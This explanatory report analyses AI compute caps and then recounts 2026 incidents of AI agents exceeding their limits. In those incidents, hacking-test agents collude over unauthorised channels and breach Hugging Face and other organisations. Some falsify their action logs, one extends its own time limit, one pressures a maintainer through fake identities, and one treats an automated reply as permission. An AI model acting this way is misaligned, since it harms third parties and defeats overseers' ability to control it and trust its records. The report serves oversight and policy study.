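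The rate of 3 times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023. According to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to falling by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The calculation assumes, incorrectly, that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could therefore be much lower, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The study also covers only pretraining and ends before reasoning models appeared, which makes it weaker evidence about current progress.

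Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests into a single capability scale and related it to training compute:

capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much ability extra compute adds when the methods stay the same, and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing large and small models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in the same generation shared the same data and algorithms. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability a year later with about one-sixth of the compute, because ln(compute) could fall by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6.

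The range around this figure is 1 to 50, mostly because *k* depends on only twelve models. Llama 2 alone gives a rate of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Extra compute added less ability in the Llama 3.1 family than in Llama 2, so the formula attributes more of the industry's progress to better methods.

Aaron Scher measured a slightly different rate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), namely how quickly other developers can match an ability that somebody has already reached. For each of several scores on an index of ten tests, he tracked the least compute any model had used to reach it and calculated how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was a 16-fold drop per year, and an average weighted toward the scores he trusted most was about 60-fold.

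Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because later developers know the goal is possible and can train on the output of models that have reached it. Scher's figures are therefore more relevant to abilities that exist when a cap begins, while the lower estimates are probably a better guide for abilities that nobody has yet.

His method is very sensitive to individual models. The rates for different scores ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example: GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 244 million times in a year. It is more likely that the two companies differed in how efficiently they trained.

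A critic who commented on Scher's post called the method unreliable and warned that newer models do well partly because their developers aim at the tests. But the critic forecast a reduction of about 13 times on the same index for the following year, not far from Scher's forecast of 20, which had an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The Epoch essay gives a guess of 10 times a year, with an interval of 2 to 50. An estimate from the prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware, is only 3.2 times a year, though it mostly reflects the cost of running models. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "several times a year."

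### How soon an ability comes under a cap

Suppose an ability now needs 100 times the compute that a cap allows. Under the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, that would be an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The time until a developer can reach the ability legally is

years = log(compute needed now / cap) / log(yearly improvement)

The table gives the result for three sizes of gap.

| Yearly improvement | Ability needs 10 times the cap | 100 times | 1,000 times |
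|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Making a cap ten times lower makes it last only about two years longer at the slowest rate and seven months longer at the fastest, and requires the authorities to supervise many more computers.

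A government could instead keep lowering the cap to hold AI ability constant. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of 3 each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² after three years. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster the treaty would leave unregistered, could do that much calculation in just over two months. At a factor of 16 each year, the limit would have to fall to about 2.4 × 10²⁰, which a single H100 could reach in a week. Counting chips would stop being a practical way to enforce the cap well before the limit fell that low.

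A cap would still slow progress, because developers now improve their models with more compute as well as better methods. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In Ho and colleagues' formula, that growth adds 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 capability units a year, and better methods add 0.30. The sum, 0.57, is close to the 0.55 units a year they observed at the frontier. A gain of 0.55 units is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and with compute frozen it would take almost two years instead of one.

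All these calculations assume that efficiency keeps improving as fast under the cap as it did before. That is the weakest assumption, because a cap also limits the experiments researchers need to improve efficiency and the scale at which they can apply their findings.

### Whether a cap would slow the research too

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the measured gains by training small models with and without various improvements made since 2012. Most improvements saved less than half the compute on their own, and combining them saved less than multiplying their separate effects would suggest.

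The main exception was the transformer, which replaced an older recurrent design called the LSTM and whose advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating this trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives an advantage of 352 times. A better balance between model size and training text, which researchers worked out in 2022, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and the other changes included in the estimate contribute 2.6. Multiplying these factors gives a total gain of about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the transformer and the better balance, the two changes that depend on scale.

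If this is right, much of what looked like a steady flow of inventions was developers getting more out of two ideas as their budgets grew, and a cap would stop those gains. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress". At 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate that ten years of algorithmic progress could amount to only about a 20-fold gain, or 1.35 times a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gap would last 15 years. But the proposed caps are at least a hundred million times higher than 10¹⁶ FLOP, and gains at that scale have been larger.

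*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a deliberately extreme model to show how much the effect of a compute cap depends on whether better algorithms can make up for limited compute. Let *T* be training compute and *A* the quality of algorithms. The usual assumption is that capability equals *A* × *T*, so better algorithms can always make up for a cap on *T*, and the cap only delays a given ability. In the extreme model, better algorithms help only while *A* is below *T*, so a cap can rule out an ability entirely. For example, if a cap holds *T* at 100 and *A* is now 10, capability can rise from 1,000 to 10,000 but no further, however good the algorithms become.

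The evidence that algorithmic gains depend on scale has serious gaps. Gundlach and colleagues trained their models with less than about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated the trend by several orders of magnitude. They ran no experiments on training data, and their account ends in 2023. Epoch AI notes that models improved considerably over one recent year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale-dependent gains would. Careful selection of text and well-designed practice tasks might help a small training run as much as a large one, in which case a cap would hardly slow progress from better data.

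A cap could also prevent some discoveries, but many take little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. A quarter of the improvements took almost no compute. Researchers limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight H100s, could still have made about half of the discoveries. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, 1/250 of the level at which monitoring of a training run would begin under MIRI's treaty.

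Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His count leaves out failed experiments and later full-scale tests, so it understates the compute the research used. But it may also overstate the compute the research needed, since researchers with less of it would presumably have designed experiments that used less. Counting inventions also gives small and large improvements equal weight. A University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and couldn't simply be scaled up from small versions.

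Among the research improvements that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects that the typical figure will be around 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. However, he was considering a cap on a research group's total compute. Most caps proposed by governments and campaigners apply to a single training run, so a company could still run thousands of smaller experiments, each below the limit.

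Some gains under a cap would require no new discoveries, because companies could adopt methods that others already use. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that compute for leading models grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while improvements shared by the whole industry added a factor of only 7.5. But some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same ability. A capped company with poor methods could therefore improve a great deal by copying a more efficient company, if it could learn how. Since many of these methods are secret, the paper predicts that they will spread more slowly than people often assume.

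A cap would therefore probably slow improvement without stopping it. Nobody knows by how much, because the whole industry has never been under a binding cap. All the data come from years when leading developers could buy more compute every few months and had less reason to economise. Under a cap, the best researchers would focus on small training runs. They might find little, or they might find improvements that nobody had looked for when it was easier to buy more chips.

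A government that imposed a cap would have to watch for a sudden acceleration in AI progress. On artificial data, Ho and colleagues' capability scale detected a sudden doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. It also gave a false alarm 38% of the time when nothing had changed, so an alarm would justify only an investigation.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require restrictions on research as well. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could interview them regularly about their work. These interviews would become much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. Research restrictions would also limit what scientists may study and publish, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

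### What a training cap leaves out

GPT-5 was considerably more capable than GPT-4.5, yet Epoch AI estimates that it took less compute to train. This was possible because pretraining is only one way to improve a model.

Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it reason for longer when it runs. According to Epoch AI, the move to reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. Models have to be trained to reason well, and a carefully written cap would count that training, but it would not count the compute used to answer each question.

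The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model took about a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests. But Scher points out that it was more expensive to use, because it cost about the same per token and wrote many more tokens. Some of what his method counts as greater efficiency is therefore computation that has moved from training to use.

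Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, leaves a second gap in a compute cap. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Similarly, a company could train a large model with 10²⁶ FLOP and use it to produce a small one with 10²⁴ FLOP. Regulators could close part of this gap by adding the large model's compute to the small one's total. They could do little about large models that already existed when the cap began, especially those with public weights. If no such model existed, distillation would be less of a threat, because someone would first have to break the cap to train one.

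Narrow systems can also be powerful with little compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues) points out that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. A cap low enough to block a dangerous system trained with that little compute would also block many harmless ones.

### What a cap on running compute would add

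A limit on the compute used to run a model would restrict long reasoning and large numbers of copies, however the model was trained. It would matter more if training compute were capped, because developers would have a stronger reason to compensate by using more compute to run the model. They now often do the opposite, using 10 to 100 times more compute in training so that the model needs about a tenth as much to run, according to an estimate cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. A capped developer could give up some of that saving and use its permitted training compute on a larger model that takes more compute to run.

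Such a limit would be hard to enforce on small clusters. Barnett notes that a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. Sixteen H100s can do about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a model with 100 billion parameters needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. An unregistered cluster of that size could therefore produce at most 32,000 tokens per second, enough for about 300 agents writing 100 tokens per second each. Memory limits would lower the number in practice.

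A cap on the compute used to run AI systems could prevent someone from deploying a million copies, but not from deploying a few hundred. If an ability becomes dangerous only with enormous amounts of reasoning, the cap would help, and the chips would probably be in data centres that inspectors already watch. If a few copies are dangerous, governments would have to track even small clusters.

### How fast an ability spreads

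OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, an open model that came close to it. Epoch AI suggests that rapid efficiency gains, perhaps together with a good deal of distillation, would explain such a short delay. The table's first column implies that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need between seven months and two years to catch up. One quick case can't establish a typical delay, but it shows that a company's lead may protect the public only briefly.

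Heim and colleagues give some reason for optimism. They argue that greater efficiency gives everybody access to abilities that only the leading models used to have, but it also helps the companies with the most compute, so the most capable models should remain with a few companies that governments can supervise. That is reassuring if defenders can use the best models to counter older ones. The argument applies less well under a cap, since the leading companies would have to stop at the limit while others caught up. It also offers little reassurance about abilities that are dangerous however far ahead the best models are, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

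A cap works best if it begins before anyone has trained the model it is meant to prevent. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and Barnett says that verifying a developer has deleted every copy is an unsolved problem. Once such a model exists, a limit on training can delay its successors, but anyone with a copy needs only enough chips to run it.

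## Observed cases of AI agents exceeding their limits

Agents have already broken limits on running time, internet access, communication with one another, and which computers they could attack. Most of the serious cases came to light in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) were testing how well agents could break into computer systems.

### Limits on time and hardware

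In 2024, researchers at the company Sakana AI and two universities built a system that used language models to propose machine-learning experiments, run them and write papers about the results. They allowed it two hours to run its code, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). The paper that introduced the system, *The AI Scientist* (2024), reports that when an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it kept launching new copies of its own program until somebody intervened, and in a third, it saved its work so often that it filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

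The last two look like ordinary programming mistakes. The edited time limit is more interesting, but human programmers often raise the limit after a time-out error too, and this one was only a line of code that the system could change. *The AI Scientist* reports that the system had minimal sandboxing, and *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports the same two years later.

ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reportedly used some of its training hardware for unrelated purposes. That would be a bigger departure than Sakana's case, where the extra time at least served the assigned experiment, and it would fit the argument that agents have reason to acquire resources whatever their task. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes ROME's training, says the training system ran agents in "secure, sandboxed environments". If the report is accurate, the sandboxes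 did not prevent this use. Far less detail is public about ROME than about the incidents of 2026, so the case is weak evidence.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, and told them to use only the specified flaw. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do.

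About 1,200 of the agents found a way to message each other. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to private database records and private code.

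The agents were trying to pass their test. The ExploitGym developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises cannot be solved by the permitted route, and most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had one of these. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks just by submitting the flag.

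Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). This agrees with the investigators' finding on motive, but Hugging Face still suffered a serious breach.

About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol. A compute cap that allowed Sol would therefore probably have allowed the research model too.

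OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. On 26 June, one gained administrator rights over a shared internal system, and on 4 July their traffic overloaded that system and caused an outage. OpenAI paused some of its tests, replaced the system (which erased the agents' messages), and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day, agents that had never seen the old messages had set up a new board, because replacing the system had not changed the models' tendency to look for such a channel.

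Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI called the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

Most of the agents stopped early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. None had found a general way to fool the scorer. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials the agents had used and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Between 13 and 19 July, agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI (2026)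 made its role public on 21 July.

### What the agents' reasoning revealed

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full chains of thought. These helped show that the agents understood they were breaking the rules, which a list of actions could not have shown. Agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and unethical, then joined because they expected the shared research to be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. At least one agent reasoned that the activity was malicious and stayed out.

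An agent that misunderstands its instructions needs clearer ones, but one that understands and disobeys them needs different training or a stronger barrier.

The agents' chains of thought were also more trustworthy in one respect than the record of their actions. The agents expected a scorer to check that record, so they looked for ways to falsify it, and some succeeded. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The investigators found only small trials of this, though they could have missed subtler examples. But the agents showed no interest in disguising their chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript would have seen them. One agent that was considering manipulating the evidence wondered, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?"

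Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why the agents ignored this risk. They suggest the reason may be that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the models had never been punished for what they wrote there. If so, this is field evidence for Korbak and colleagues' 2025 advice that developers should be wary of grading a model's reasoning. It also complicates the use of a separate monitor that sees only actions, because that monitor needs a log the agent can't alter.

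The agents' reasoning did not help stop the attack because investigators read it only afterwards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the guardrails the company uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI is assessing its own product, but the claim is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing. It also implies that the models OpenAI had made most dangerous, by removing their filters for the test, ran with less supervision than the models it sells.

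The transcripts were hard to read in full because many ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged 5 million tokens, or roughly 3.75 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours to read one and about 180 working years to read them all. The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI provided for free.

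These agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early version of a chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the Sol agent that summarised the incident did not make clear that the code was malicious. A second Sol agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the code.

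The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the evidence, even though it had also taken part in the attack. They saw no sign of deception but were not confident that they would have noticed it. People found much of the material hard to follow without context, although other agents often seemed to understand the messages immediately.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, could remove confidential information from the report, and allowed only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. More importantly, they did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR has argued that independent investigators should do this, for instance by checking whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the behaviour. Until someone does, people outside OpenAI can't tell whether the company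 has addressed the cause. Outside researchers can't question the research model either, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it.

### Tests that reached other organisations

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its own cybersecurity tests. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a configuration mistake had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the first breach to April, about three months before the disclosure. The containment was partly missing, so the models did not have to defeat it. A developer who relies on containment therefore has to keep checking that it is still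 in place.

In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files.

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI tested seven models in hacking exercises on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the models' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, some of them directed at real people. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. The agent also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

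Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run, out of 35. The remaining five models overstepped in none of their 44 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents built on what an earlier one had left, and this weakens the evidence for a large difference between models.

On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped every run within about an hour of discovering what had happened. It found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

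The set-up clearly contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had to exceed the permitted scope to solve the exercise. The prompt listed the networks that agents could attack but, OpenAI notes, gave no explicit instructions on how they could use the internet. AISI had not thought such instructions were necessary for models with alignment training. Willison describes the institute as having "accidentally attacked other companies", which rightly puts some of the responsibility on the people running the test. But the faulty prompts are only part of the explanation, because some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

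No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox, though they had less reason to because they already had internet access. AISI has since introduced tighter network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each exercise has a legitimate solution. It will also require a justification each time it allows internet access.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated internet

AISI then used what it had learned to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, this time with simulated targets. With its filters off, Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Help Net Security reports that Astra still attacked simulated internet targets, but only occasionally. A similar clarification had cut such attacks from 12%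 to 0.4% in the AISI runs reported in Astra's system card.

Clearer instructions evidently reduce the risk a great deal and take almost no effort to write. Some risk remains, though, and developers now run agents in very large numbers. At a rate of 0.4%, 20,000 agents given the same exercise would carry out about 80 attacks.

Astra's stated reasons are consistent with ambiguity being part of the problem. When it went ahead despite the instructions, it argued that the attack was harmless or had not been forbidden, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. It also often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did, but this is an improvement only if someone is there to refuse. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was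 probably automated.

Astra looked more dangerous than Sol in these independent tests but much safer in OpenAI's own. At the launch, OpenAI said that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, points out that the announcement left out the independent findings. The tests may have differed in how clearly they marked what was off-limits, or Astra may have learned to respect only the kinds of boundary that OpenAI had thought to train it on. AISI said that assessing a model also requires finding failures that earlier models never showed, and called this an open technical question.

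The 29.2% figure is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. AISI modelled the test on a known failure and gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have encouraged it to try something more drastic. Astra may also have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. It might have attacked more freely if it thought nothing was real, or behaved better if it suspected a test.

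### Pauses and a shelved model

The incidents interrupted OpenAI's work several times. In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It held back a larger training run until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place, and was still delaying some smaller experiments after that.

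OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, after an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its network access on 20 September. The company said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Punto Informatico also mentions the suspension.

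These pauses give some idea of how much a developer can lose when its limits are weak. If training becomes between 3 and 16 times more efficient each year, a rival that keeps working through a two-week pause gains the equivalent of about 4% to 11% more compute. That is a modest loss for the developer, but shelving a finished model is a much larger one, because the company has already paid to train it and gets no revenue from it. Developers who object to the expense of containment and monitoring should weigh it against these losses. The pauses also show that a leading company will sometimes hold back without being legally required to, although in this case its agents had already broken into other organisations' systems.

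### How often agents stay within their limits

These incidents don't show how often agents exceed their limits, because cases in which a limit holds usually go unreported. Nearly all the detailed evidence also comes from hacking tests, in which developers had switched off safeguards and given agents very hard or even impossible tasks.

In the Hugging Face case, the estimated rate depends heavily on which agents one counts. The 1,200 agents that used the message board were 6% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, and 2.4% if it launched 50,000. But of the agents already on the board when the attack began, more than nine in ten took part. A low average can therefore hide a very high rate among agents that have an impossible task and contact with other agents.

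OpenAI's simulated coding tasks probably come closest to measuring normal use. The judge flagged 34 serious cases for Astra, about one in 1,600 tasks, but the true rate could be higher because the judge relied on Astra's reasoning.

Reports of failures are incomplete too. Anthropic's breaches went unreported for months, and AISI is auditing its past tests for behaviour it may have missed. An organisation that doesn't keep full records, or never reviews them, may report no incidents even when some have occurred.

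### A harder test in December

In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had built with strong defences and no planned way in. This was a test of ability, and the agents, which had no internet access, stayed inside it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrative control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

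Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models' safeguards were off, some of the network's usual protections were missing, and a configuration error let the models start closer to their target than AISI had intended. Errors like this make it harder to judge how well a sound defence would have worked. But Anthropic and AISI have both made them while testing dangerous models, so anyone planning to contain an agent should expect some.

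The result matters for containment because the systems that contain an agent rely on many of the same kinds of protection as a company network. Sol helped break into Hugging Face in July, and the newer models reliably pass a test that Sol cannot. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that this does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. The simulated network had no such team, human or automated, to respond to the attack. A developer can supply one for its own agents if it monitors them while they run.
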